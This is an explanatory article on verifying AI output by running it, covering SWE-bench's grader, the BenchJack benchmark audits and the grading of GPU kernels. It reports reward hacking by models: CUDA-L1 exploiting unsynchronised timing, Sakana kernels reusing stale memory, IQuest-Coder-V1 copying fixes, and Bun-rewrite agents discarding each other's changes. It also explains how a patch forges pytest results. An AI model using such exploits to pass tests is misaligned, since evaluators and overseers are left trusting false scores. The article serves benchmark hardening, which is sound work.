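# Running untrusted AI output in order to verify it

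## Why checking AI output often means running it

Execution-based verification means judging software by running it and observing what it does. Programmers have long tested their own work this way, and people now check much of AI systems' output the same way. A test suite runs a model's code on inputs with known answers. A proof assistant, software for writing and machine-checking mathematical proofs, runs the small programs that a proof may contain. A build tool downloads and runs the outside packages that a project lists. Often nobody has read the output beforehand, so the computer doing the checking runs instructions that nobody has reason to trust.

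People accept running AI output to verify it because checking takes little work. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that some tasks, such as sudoku, take far less work to check than to do. Wei notes that code is tedious to check by reading, but once someone has written tests with ample coverage, they can check any given solution quickly. In other cases checking saves no work. Wei's examples are following another person's data-processing program, which can take as long as writing one, and fact-checking an essay, which can take longer than composing it. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces the optimistic intuition that checking is easier to NP, a class of problems that computer scientists define roughly by how easy the solutions are to verify. A sudoku solution is one fixed grid, but a program is much harder to verify because it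 has to behave properly on every input it may ever meet.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large example of checking AI output by running it. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and Anthropic owns it. Sumner, who wrote the first version and now works for Anthropic, used a pre-release Anthropic model to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days in May 2026 and added just over a million lines. Other instances of the model reviewed the changes, and Sumner watched the process and tried the result by hand, but his condition for merging was that Bun's existing test suite pass on every platform. On one Linux system, that suite made about 1.39 million checks. He puts the cost at around $165,000 at API prices and estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers a year.

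The pass was good evidence, but 19 known regressions got through, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` evaluates its argument in every build, whereas Rust omits `debug_assert!` from release builds, along with any code inside it.

### From submission to verdict

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order, and the system returns a short Python file. That file is the artifact, meaning the AI output under test. A typical check of it goes as follows.

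1. A script copies the file into a verification environment: a machine, or a closed-off part of one, with a Python interpreter, the test files and whatever network access somebody has left on.
2. The test program loads the file. Loading a Python file already executes every instruction that stands outside a function, so the artifact is running before the first test begins.
3. The test program calls the function with 3, 1, 2 and compares the result with 1, 2, 3. It does the same with an empty list, a list with repeated numbers and so on.
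4. The test runner counts successes and failures and writes a report.
5. Another script reads the report and puts out the verdict, which may be a pass, a fail or a score.

The programs that do the comparing, counting and reading make up the grader. A trustworthy verdict also depends on the interpreter, the expected answers, the report file and the operating system, which together with the grader form the trusted base. The artifact is not part of that base, but it commonly runs in the same process as the tests, with the same rights to read and write files.

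Real projects need much more setup than a sorting function. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists a Docker image with dependencies at fixed versions, a curated test suite and a working test runner as requirements. A Docker image is a packaged file system from which a tester starts an isolated copy, and dependencies are the outside software that the artifact needs. Many company and legacy codebases have no reproducible environment or no adequate tests, and automated tools for building environments succeed on only a limited share of projects.

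The grader is itself software and can be wrong even when the artifact does nothing unusual. While building a benchmark from 267 existing tasks, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026, *VerifierBench*) discarded 45 because their original graders were faulty. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They discarded 35 of those 37 because the script that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes. Sumner evidently had this kind of fault in mind when he confirmed by hand, before merging, that Bun's tests were running and not being skipped.

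Graders also wrongly reject valid solutions. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write graders, which accepted on average between 21% and 70% of valid solutions, depending on the model, and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. In one banking task, the model's list of permitted tools omitted a harmless look-up that the task allowed, so its grader failed all nine valid solutions. A high rejection rate for invalid solutions can therefore make a grader look better than it is. In the records that the team analysed, most of the wrongful rejections came from graders that rejected every solution.

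### Escapes and false passes

Running an artifact can lead to two kinds of failure. In an escape, the code gains access that its sandbox (the restricted environment it runs in) should have denied, and affects something outside, such as another machine or an account on a remote server. In a false pass, the grader passes an artifact that does not do its job, which can happen even if the code stays inside the sandbox.

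A wrong test result and harm from running the code can each occur without the other. For example, a sorting function could sort perfectly but, while the tests run, also send the machine's stored passwords out through a network connection that the sandbox should have blocked. The function correctly passes its sorting tests, and no improvement to those tests would have caught the leak.

A program can pass its tests without working, even if it does nothing a sandbox would block. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who breed programs by variation and selection, including users of GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty code. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a buggy sorting program, the tests checked whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which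 got full marks because an empty list contains nothing out of order. A stronger sandbox would have changed nothing, since the program accessed no files it shouldn't have. The fix is a test that also checks whether the output contains the input numbers.

In another GenProg experiment, the grader compared each program's output with target answers stored in text files. One candidate program deleted those files when it ran, and the grader then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. This too was a false pass, but better test cases would not have prevented it, because the experimenters had left the answers where the candidate could alter them.

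Escape from a sandbox is not always easy to distinguish from ordinary damage. Some of Bun's tests write gigabytes to disk, and some start about 10,000 processes. Sumner limited memory and processor time and separated the process lists, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. He does not mention a limit on disk space, so strictly speaking the code gained no access that the sandbox was meant to deny. The verdicts were not at fault either. How much harm such an accident does depends on what else is on the machine, and *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) reports anecdotally that some researchers run model-written code on a personal laptop with few or no protections.

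### Why reading the code is not enough

A checker that only read the artifact would avoid the risks of running it, but Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none has.

The sorting example shows why. Suppose a checker could read any program and always determine whether it sorts. Take any program P and write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts its own input. The new program sorts if and only if P eventually stops, so the checker could also determine whether any program stops. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing had already shown that no general procedure can solve it.

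Rice's theorem rules out a single method that is always right about the behaviour of all programs, but people can and do prove particular programs correct. Because the theorem concerns only behaviour, a checker can still decide whether the text of a file contains a certain instruction, though not in general whether the program ever reaches it. A conservative analysis accepts only programs it can show to be safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Restricted languages can exclude certain errors, and some answers come with a certificate, extra data that lets a simple program confirm them without running the artifact.

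Running a program does not avoid the theorem's limits either, because a test shows only what the program did on the inputs tested. A sorting function that fails only on lists of more than a million numbers will pass every test that uses shorter lists.

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) tested how well a language model could check code by reading it without running it. The model could explore a project's files and had to decide whether a patch (a proposed change to the code) would give the same test results as a reference solution, stating its premises and tracing each test in writing. On 200 patches by an AI agent, half correct and half incorrect, its answers agreed with the real test results 93% of the time. On 170 pairs of patches that the researchers had picked to be difficult, the figure was 88.8%.

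The remaining errors are the ones a tired human reviewer would make. The model stopped following an execution path too early, guessed what a library function did from its name, or noticed a difference and dismissed it. In one of the paper's examples, a patch to the web framework Django called a function named `format`. This looks like Python's built-in function, but Django defines its own `format`, which crashes when given a plain number, as anyone who ran the line would have seen. The model missed the problem when it reasoned freely and caught it when it had to trace the call.

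Zeng and colleagues trained a model to score patches without running them. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random correct patch above a random incorrect one, was 81.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests, and 72.1% on a second set. This is much less reliable than a test suite but may be enough for some purposes. When the team used the scores as the reward for training a coding model, the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that the model resolved rose from 60.6% to 62.0%, compared with 62.4% when the rewards came from real test runs. Training the scorer still depended on execution, because the team kept only the examples in which the judgement of a patch matched a real test result. The scorer also needs a reference solution for comparison.

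### Passing without doing the task

GenProg repairs a program by producing variants of it, counting the tests each one passes, and making more new variants from those that pass more. In one project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none. Nobody programmed it to cheat, but this kind of selection preserves whatever raises the score. If a loophole is easier to reach than a working repair, it will tend to turn up first.

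This is usually called reward hacking. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) define it as maximising a score without performing the intended task, and report that it emerges spontaneously in frontier models. Modern training applies a similar selection pressure through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build such a training environment. An exploitable flaw in a grader can therefore produce a wrong verdict and also shape what the model learns.

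A language model searches less blindly than GenProg because it can read the tests and has seen many test frameworks in its training data. Some pressure towards shortcuts appeared even in the Bun project, where instances of the model worked through failing tests until none remained. Sumner noticed suspiciously long comments documenting workarounds, and he told the reviewing instances to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it. He said the problem stopped within a few hours.

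Some artifacts are hostile. Rabin and colleagues mention developers who deliberately train a model to insert malicious code, and users who manipulate a model's input to get harmful output. But when an artifact deletes the answer file, the person running the check usually cannot tell whether the cause was malice, training pressure or a bug, and the verdict is worthless in every case.

### Finished artifacts and acting agents

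If a model returns a finished sorting function, a tester can run it for a few seconds in a fresh environment with no network access, then delete the environment. Rabin and colleagues distinguish a "solving" step, in which the model produces its output, from a "scoring" step, in which the assessor may wrap that output in unit tests and execute it. With a finished artifact like this function, the danger begins at the scoring step.

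An agent is an AI system that issues commands, reads the results and continues from there, sometimes for hours. It may install software, edit files, start background processes and run the tests itself many times. The agent is then executing code as part of solving the task, and by the time anyone grades the work, it has already changed the state of the machine.

Wang and colleagues distinguish the two situations in their catalogue of benchmark flaws. In an isolation failure, the agent and grader share an environment or even a process, so anything the agent changed may affect the evaluation. Remote code execution into the evaluator needs no shared workspace, because the grader itself runs the submission, perhaps on a server that the agent never touched. For a finished artifact, the main task is to keep the answers and the verdict out of reach of the code under test. With an agent, the tester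 should also move the finished work to a clean environment before grading it.

A clean final check can't prevent problems while the agent is still working. Wang and colleagues list unrestricted internet access and administrator rights among the excessive permissions that can lead to escapes, yet a coding agent often needs some network access and fairly broad rights over files to build a project. The Bun rewrite had a mild form of this problem about two minutes into the main translation run, when instances of the model began using version-control commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished changes. Sumner had to forbid those commands. The tests that decided the merge ran later, on build machines for Linux, macOS and Windows. Those machines received whatever the agents had committed, so it matters that Sumner also counted the skipped and deleted tests and found none.

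## SWE-bench: a patch that runs beside its own tests

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI systems that repair software. Its tasks come from resolved GitHub issues, and the original 2023 set drew on 12 open-source Python projects, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. The model receives the project and a description of the problem and returns a patch, which counts only if it passes hidden tests. SWE-bench moved its evaluation into Docker containers in June 2024 and two months later released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had confirmed were solvable.

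### How SWE-bench reaches a verdict

A submission contains a task identifier, the model's name and the text of the patch. SWE-bench's *Harness API* documents the evaluation code, which processes the submission in these steps.

1. It starts a new container from an image made for that task. The image holds the project as it stood before the developers' fix, with its dependencies already installed.
2. It copies the patch into the container and applies it. If that fails, it restores the project and tries up to three other ways of applying the patch.
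3. It runs a script that puts the developers' versions of the listed test files in place, which undoes any changes the model made to those files. The script then starts the tests.
4. It saves everything the tests print to a file outside the container.
5. A parser, a small program written for that project's style of test output, reads the file and records whether each named test passed, failed, crashed or was skipped.
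6. It compares these results with two lists. The tests on one list failed before the developers' fix and must now pass. The tests on the other list passed before the fix and must still pass.

A patch resolves the task only if it passes the tests on both lists. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* applies the same rule and counts every imperfect result as a failure, including a patch that fixes only half the bug and one that fixes all of it but breaks another feature.

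 Attempts that produce no valid patch also count as failures in that 2026 study, which used SWE-bench's official evaluation service.

SWE-bench counts a skipped test as a failure if it is on the must-fix list, but not if it is on the list of tests that passed before the patch. SWE-bench's developers explain in a code comment that if skipped must-fix tests didn't count as failures, a patch that made the runner skip all of them would score as a full solution.

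SWE-bench builds its images in three layers, for language tools, project dependencies and the individual task, and storing them all takes about 2,000 GB, according to its *Evaluation Harness Reference*. After a run, the patch, test script and complete test output for every task remain on disk, according to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, so anyone with access to them can investigate a suspicious pass later.

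### A patch can rewrite its own results

SWE-bench follows the advice to grade an agent's finished work in a clean environment. Only the patch reaches the new container, so background processes and altered tools on the agent's own machine cannot affect the verdict. The parser also runs outside the container. But the tests have to load the patched code, so the patch runs alongside the tests that grade it.

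Many Python projects run their tests with a program called pytest, which automatically loads certain configuration files in a project. Code in such a file can change how pytest reports results. SWE-bench restores the test files on its list but keeps other files that a patch adds. Wang and colleagues wrote a patch with a nine-line configuration file that changed every reported result to a pass. The parser then read a properly formatted list of passes and marked the task as resolved, although the patch had fixed nothing.

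The patch produced a false pass without escaping the container, editing a protected test or touching the parser. SWE-bench drew its trust boundary in the wrong place. Pytest belongs to the trusted base because the verdict depends on what it prints, but the patch runs in the same process and can change pytest's behaviour.

By November 2026, SWE-bench had added a partial fix. The evaluation script now records the test command's exit status, a number that is zero if everything went well. The grader rejects a run if this number indicates a problem but the log contains no failed test. The exit status of the whole script would not have worked, because the script ends by resetting the test files and its status describes that last step.

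This check catches a patch that forges the log but not the exit status. It protects less against a patch that controls the test process, because that process also supplies the exit status. If no exit status was recorded, the grader relies on the log alone.

### How BenchJack looks for flaws

Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted their causes into eight classes. Four concern how a grader runs or trusts code: a shared environment, code execution in the grader, trust in untrusted output, and excess permissions. The other four are reference answers the agent can access, answers that manipulate a language model judge, text matching so loose that one long answer fits many questions, and scoring rules that check something easier than the task.

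They turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. Some concern the layout of the machine, such as whether the grader runs outside the agent's container. Others describe quick experiments, such as submitting an empty answer to every task. Any task that awards points for an empty answer has a faulty scoring rule. For each input to the scoring code, reviewers should ask what would happen if the agent controlled it.

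BenchJack automates this review with a coding agent, which was Claude Code in the team's experiments. The agent first finds where an evaluation starts, which code computes the score, and where the tested agent's output enters that code. It then searches for all eight classes of flaw, with help from conventional code scanners, and records each flaw's location, severity and affected tasks. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs the benchmark with it. The team chose the benchmark's own score as the target because a high score is easier to confirm than a written claim that some code is unsafe.

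An exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way and use a default or minimal agent. It may use only information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation. Without these conditions, an exploit could edit the grader beforehand and produce any score.

The team audited ten benchmarks, ranging in size from FrontierSWE, a set of 17 software projects, to NetArena, which has 5,030 network management tasks. BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On AgentBench, its score stayed below 90% because the tasks are so varied that the exploit worked on only some of them. Eight of the ten had a major flaw in one of the classes that concern execution.

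BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws. That total is less certain than the scores, since a working exploit confirms only the flaws it uses. Most of the flaws affect either one task or a whole benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task can raise the score more than dozens that each affect a single task. The number of flaws in a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could cheat on it.

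The study shows that these exploits exist, but not how often models use them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe frontier models using them in normal evaluations, and that some might be hard for models to create. A published SWE-bench score may therefore involve no cheating. They do cite one model that used a different loophole. IQuest-Coder-V1 got about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying the developers' fixes from the project's history.

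### Four flaws in how graders run code

BenchJack found relatively few cases in which the agent and grader shared a container or process, but in those cases a single exploit could usually be used on every task, because it didn't depend on the individual problem. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, runs its tests in the container the agent has just used, usually with administrator rights. The checklist recommends running the grader in a separate environment. Where that is impossible, it recommends using file permissions to keep the agent away from the grading scripts, and checking that the scripts are unchanged before running them.

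A grader can run an artifact without anyone intending it. In AgentBench's database tasks, the agent submits a list of answers that should be plain data, but the grader passed some of them to a Python function that executes text as a program. A submitted answer could therefore run with the grader's permissions and change how the grader compared every later answer. Flaws that allowed code execution in the grader were the most severe that BenchJack found. Reading the answer strictly as data fixed this one, and the fix held when BenchJack tried again.

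**Trust in untrusted output** means that the grader relies on a message the artifact could have written or changed, even though the grader may run no foreign code. SWE-bench's test log is one example. In FrontierSWE, the grading program writes the score to a file for a separate program to read, but the agent could write to the same folder before grading began. Wang and colleagues place SWE-bench Verified in this class in their main results, but use it in an appendix to illustrate a shared environment. Both labels fit, because the patch can falsify the log only by running alongside the tests.

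Unnecessary permissions rarely produce a false pass alone, but they determine how much damage another flaw can do. AgentBench ran its database container with administrator rights and access to the channel that controls Docker on the host machine, though the tasks needed neither. With these permissions, a single submitted answer that exploited the code-execution flaw could have taken control of the host instead of only gaining a false pass.

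In a milder case, SWE-bench's code gives every container an extra administrative permission because some tests use a web browser, and some browsers need the permission to run their own sandboxes. The checklist recommends deciding permissions task by task instead. The nine-line exploit did not need this permission, which Wang and colleagues removed in their repaired version.

### Which repairs held

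Wang and colleagues tested repairs by having a second coding agent change the benchmark to block a working exploit, after which BenchJack looked for a new one. After one round, almost all the original exploits had stopped working, but on most benchmarks BenchJack found a way around the repair. The table gives the tasks that BenchJack could still pass without solving them, for seven of the ten benchmarks.

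| Benchmark | Type of task | Still exploitable after one repair round |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Using websites | 52 of 812 (6%) |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 29 of 369 (8%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairing software | 171 of 731 (23%) |
| NetArena | Managing networks | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| SkillsBench | Coding and related skills | 79 of 88 (90%) |
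| Terminal-Bench | Using a command line | 228 of 241 (95%) |

The team ran three rounds on the four benchmarks where the first repair had cut the exploitable share by more than half: WebArena, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and AgentBench. All four ended below 10%. WebArena and OSWorld reached zero, meaning that BenchJack found no further exploit, though a more capable attacker might still find one.

SWE-bench Verified was not in that group. Its repaired version rejected patches that added known configuration files, and it accepted a result only if the test's name looked genuine. BenchJack then put its code in an ordinary part of the project, which the tests must import to test anything. A list of forbidden files cannot block that route without also blocking legitimate patches. The new exploit failed on 100 tasks, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, because most came from Django, whose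 tests print results in a format that the forgery often failed to match.

SWE-bench Pro is a related benchmark that OpenAI recommended when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It fared better because its repairs changed the layout of the verification environment. The container could no longer write to its main working folder or use the network, and the parser ran outside it. BenchJack passed 23% of the tasks overall: 171 of the 266 in Python projects (64%) and none of the 465 in projects written in other languages. The outside parser still accepted log lines that code inside the container had forged.

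Terminal-Bench shows that protecting a message on its way to the grader is not enough. The repair surrounded the test output with a random code that the agent could not guess. But the agent had administrator rights in the same container and could replace the program that ran the tests, so forged results arrived with the correct code around them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of a lasting repair is whether the data that the grader reads comes from a different user account, process or container from the agent's.

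### Grading in the agent's own container

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 software-engineering tasks that keeps the agent and grader in one container and adds safeguards around the grading. The grader is a language model, GPT-6 Sol, which reads a record of the agent's actions, inspects and runs the code, and judges the work against criteria that the agent never sees. For 44 of the tasks, it also receives the output of automatic checks, mostly the project's own tests. The grader treats that output only as evidence, so a forged list of passes does not by itself decide the verdict, although it can in SWE-bench.

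Several safeguards reduce the danger of the shared environment. The benchmark stops any processes the agent left running, both before grading begins and after the automatic checks. The grading tools run isolated from the workspace, the folder that contains the project, so they do not pick up replacements or settings from the agent's files. This should also make the grader less likely to run code by accident. The grader ignores instructions and automatic scripts the agent leaves in the workspace.

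The benchmark also takes the grade directly from the grader's output instead of from a file that the agent could modify, which was the weakness in FrontierSWE. It compares the grader program's digital fingerprint with that of the official release. When it collects the agent's changes, it does not rely on the project's version-control settings, since an agent could use those to hide an edit.

The network rules limit the agent and the grader to the servers that run their models. Heiner and colleagues list no comparable limit on the agent's rights inside the container, but they check afterwards for altered system packages, which suggests that an agent may be able to alter them.

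The benchmark also records tamper flags, such as a modified grader program or a score file that existed before grading. These flags don't fix any of the four flaws, but they give reviewers a reason to examine an attempt more closely. To keep answers away from the agent, the benchmark adds the criteria to the container only after the agent's turn ends and withholds any project history after the starting point. Withholding that history closes the loophole that IQuest-Coder-V1 used.

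There is less evidence for these safeguards than against SWE-bench. Heiner and colleagues do not report trying to break them or how often the flags appeared. In a separate study, three other candidate graders agreed with a software engineer on 85% to 86% of individual criteria, about as often as a second engineer did. That supports using a model to judge ordinary work, but it does not show how well GPT-6 Sol, which was not among the three, would detect an attempt to deceive it.

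### When tests must import the artifact

An ordinary Python test runs in the same process as the code it calls, so even with these safeguards, that code can interfere with the test runner before any result reaches the grader. Stopping leftover processes does not prevent this, because the code interferes during the test, when it is supposed to be running.

In sudo L7, the grader can compare the test output with the agent's changes and may detect that something is wrong. But the verdict then depends on a model detecting the manipulation, often by reading code. Ugare and Chandra's model made mistakes even on patches that were not written to deceive it, and deceptive code could be harder to judge.

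A stronger arrangement runs the artifact in one process and compares the answers in another. The tester sends the numbers 3, 1, 2 to the process that contains the sorting function and receives a list back as plain data. The tester holds the expected answer and does the comparison, so the function cannot change how its list is judged. The two processes also need separate permissions, or the function might still reach the tester's files. Wang and colleagues applied this kind of separation to two SkillsBench tasks. On at least one, it kept the expected results out of the artifact's reach and the new exploit failed.

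Running the tests in a separate process from the code works well for tasks with simple inputs and outputs. It is much harder for SWE-bench, because developers wrote its tests for their own projects. These tests often call internal functions, temporarily replace parts of the program or inspect objects in memory, all of which are hard to do from another process. Someone would have to rewrite many of the tests, and a rewritten test might check something slightly different.

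Reviewing the saved patch is probably the most useful safeguard for an existing SWE-bench pass. If the patch is short and changes only the faulty function, the reviewer has little reason to suspect the test log. If it also changes how the package loads or how the tests run, the reviewer should find out why before accepting the pass. Neither this review nor separate processes would make up for weak tests, such as the ones that accepted GenProg's empty list.

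## GPU kernels: code judged by its measured speed

A GPU kernel is a routine that runs on a graphics processor, typically one arithmetic step of a neural network, such as multiplying two matrices. Faster kernels make a network cheaper to train and use, so researchers now ask AI systems for kernels and rank the results by speed. The grader must check whether each kernel computes the right numbers and measure how long it takes.

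Speed is harder to check than correctness. A tester can save the artifact's numerical output and compare it in another process, as with the sorting function, or a year later. Running time can be measured only while the artifact runs on a real chip, and the timer's reading is the only record of it. The time also varies with the chip's clock speed and with what its fast cache memory holds. The artifact usually shares a process with the timer and with the reference, the trusted code that supplies the right answers.

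Graders also tend to measure correctness and speed in different runs. A typical grader calls the routine a few times to check its outputs, then times many more calls without checking their outputs. A routine that does its arithmetic only in the first few calls therefore passes the correctness check and is timed on calls that skip the work.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming its graphics processors. The system used language models to translate operations written in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, into CUDA. It compared each translation's output with PyTorch's, then used an evolutionary search to produce faster versions of the correct ones.

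*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system tested on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU kernels written by AI. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. Sakana advertised far larger gains of 10 to 100 times for common operations, and Lange and colleagues reported 381 times for one of them on the project page. They also released more than 17,000 "verified" GPU kernels.

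Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reported that a Twitter user had examined the code Sakana published and found that some of the GPU kernels exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes the statement that Sakana had issued by 24 February, four days after the date on the paper. The company admitted the memory exploit and said the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, said it had made the evaluation and timing code more robust, and promised a revised paper. Before the announcement, Sakana had discarded early results that reused the output of a previous PyTorch run, but it had missed the other exploits.

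The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), appeared in September 2025. It reports an average speed-up of 3.13 times for an updated system on 200 KernelBench tasks, or 1.49 times without the tasks considered compromised. Its tables list 88 such tasks. The two averages do not directly correct the February figures, because the updated system used newer models. But the lower one is consistent with the estimate that Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, had given in the meantime, which was that the real gains would be closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* later reported a similar average, 1.56 times, on KernelBench's 100 simplest tasks, though against a different baseline.

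In 74 of the 88 compromised tasks, the problem was a wasteful PyTorch reference, not cheating. One of these tasks multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference carries out the full multiplication, and a GPU kernel that skipped the zeros ran 51 times faster. The kernel gives the right answer for any input, and the speedup is real. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accurately reports a 64-fold gain on the same task as a success for its own system. But a gain like this mostly measures how slow the reference was, and a buyer can learn little from it about likely speedups on code that a competent programmer has already tuned.

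Another task ends with a softmax, an operation that rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. In this task every list has a single entry, so the softmax always gives 1, whatever the input. A GPU kernel that filled in this constant scored a 124x speed-up. Because the constant is correct for every input, only a different task would have helped, not more test inputs.

### Memory that still holds the answer

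Sakana's statement does not explain how the memory exploit worked, but other teams found a fault in KernelBench that would fit the description. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write GPU kernels, reports that the grader ran the PyTorch reference immediately before the kernel under test. Programs often reuse released memory without wiping it, so the tested kernel could receive the block that had just held the reference's output, with the right numbers still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would then pass. *KernelBench v0.1*, Stanford Scaling Intelligence's update to the benchmark, lists the extreme case, code that computes nothing, among common tricks.

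*Kevin* fixed this by running the tested GPU kernel before the reference, so there was no reference answer for the kernel to reuse. NVIDIA's benchmark, *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), goes further by computing the reference outputs separately and sending them to the process that runs the submission.

A GPU kernel can also compute the result once, during the correctness check, and store it with the input's memory address. When a timed run uses an input at the same address, the kernel returns the stored result. Lin and colleagues therefore copy the inputs before every timed run and shift the memory addresses by 256 bytes each time. They also check correctness several times with new random inputs.

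### Work that the timer does not wait for

The CPU places GPU jobs in a queue, which CUDA calls a stream, and continues before they finish. The usual timer puts one marker in the main stream before the routine being tested and another after it, then measures the time between them. If the routine sends its work to a different stream, the GPU reaches the second marker almost at once, so the measured time is very short even though the work is still running.

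Li and colleagues trained CUDA-L1 with measured speed as the reward, and the model learned to exploit this loophole. The exploit produced an apparent 18-fold speed-up, although the computation was no faster. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that 82 of 250 CUDA-L1 runs were affected. The CUDA-L1 paper reports an average speed-up of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42, so a minority of very large gains accounts for much of the average. These gains are also the most likely to come from exploits or wasteful reference code, so the median is the safer figure to quote.

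The fix is full synchronisation, which makes the timer wait until the chip has finished all its work in every stream. Lin and colleagues do this, count the program's active threads, and forbid additional streams. They accept that the ban also rules out some legitimate techniques, because the heavy GPU kernels used in language models usually gain little from extra streams.

Synchronisation does not help if the timed run does no work. One submission to SOL-ExecBench had a pass that was supposed to record a sequence of GPU operations for later replay. That pass computed and filled in the right answer, but the recording was empty, so each timed replay did nothing. A grader could catch this by giving the timed runs fresh inputs and checking their outputs.

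Code running in the same process as the timer can also replace it, much as the SWE-bench patch changed what pytest reported. Lin and colleagues check before and after each run that the timing functions are still at their original memory addresses. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes a stronger defense, running the timer and the accuracy check in separate processes that the GPU kernel cannot reach. The measured interval includes work by any thread, stream or process, and stale results soon make the model's output diverge enough to fail the accuracy check.

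Restricting what an agent may edit gives less protection. In the workflow of *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents can change only the GPU kernel, while the grader, data and reference stay fixed. This protects the files, but the finished code can still change the grader's memory if it runs in the grader's process.

### Inputs too few or too regular

Li and colleagues tested with 1,000 random inputs because they considered the five used in earlier work too few. More inputs help only if they produce noticeably different outputs. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence, the research organisation METR removed 43 KernelBench tasks when it reviewed the benchmark. On some, every correct output was around 0.01 or smaller, so a routine that returned zeros could pass. On others, the output hardly changed from one random input to the next.

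KernelBench's developers repaired most of the faulty tasks and replaced the rest. They also added an option, off by default, to draw inputs from several statistical distributions. Lange and colleagues' replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, varies the input sizes and the network's starting values. These tests showed that some honest speed-ups did not carry over to other conditions. The optimised GPU kernels for layer normalisation, a common rescaling step, performed worse on sizes that were not used during optimisation, while those for part of an image-recognition network kept their advantage. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies the same idea to whole tasks by evaluating agents' code on a set that the agents cannot access.

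Inputs can also be too small to time reliably. Starting a GPU kernel takes a short, fixed time, and dozens of KernelBench tasks finished in microseconds, so the measurement could be mostly start-up time. The developers enlarged the inputs until each of the simpler tasks took between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

### The hardware-limit test

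A GPU kernel cannot finish before the chip has moved the necessary data and done the necessary arithmetic. The chip's published specifications therefore give a minimum time, which the artifact has no way to alter:

minimum time = the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ arithmetic throughput)

Suppose the task is to add two arrays of a billion 32-bit numbers each on an NVIDIA H100, whose memory can move about 3.35 terabytes per second.

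1. A 32-bit number takes 4 bytes, so each array takes 4 gigabytes.
2. The chip has to read two arrays and write a third, which makes 12 gigabytes.
3. Moving 12 gigabytes at 3,350 gigabytes per second takes about 3.6 milliseconds. The additions need much less time than that, so memory sets the limit.
4. PyTorch takes, say, 4.5 milliseconds, and the grader reports 0.25 milliseconds for the AI system's version, an apparent speed-up of 18 times.
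5. To achieve that, the chip would have had to move 48 terabytes per second, more than 14 times what its memory can deliver.

The timed run cannot have read all the input and written all the output, so the verdict is a false pass. The tester can tell this without knowing which fault caused it. The calculation also shows that an honest programmer could hope for a speedup of at most about 1.26 times here.

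For other operations, arithmetic sets the limit. Stanford Scaling Intelligence gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on the same chip. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Someone who calculated only the memory time would think a claimed time of 0.05 milliseconds was possible.

The test catches only impossible times. A routine that skipped a tenth of the addition could easily take more than 3.6 milliseconds and go unnoticed. The limit can also be wrong. If a tester calculated it from the full matrix multiplication in the diagonal-matrix task, the honest GPU kernel that skipped the zeros might appear impossibly fast. Lin and colleagues' tool has this weakness because it uses the sizes of the arrays and ignores their values. They therefore treat a time below the limit as a reason to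 examine both the submission and the limit.

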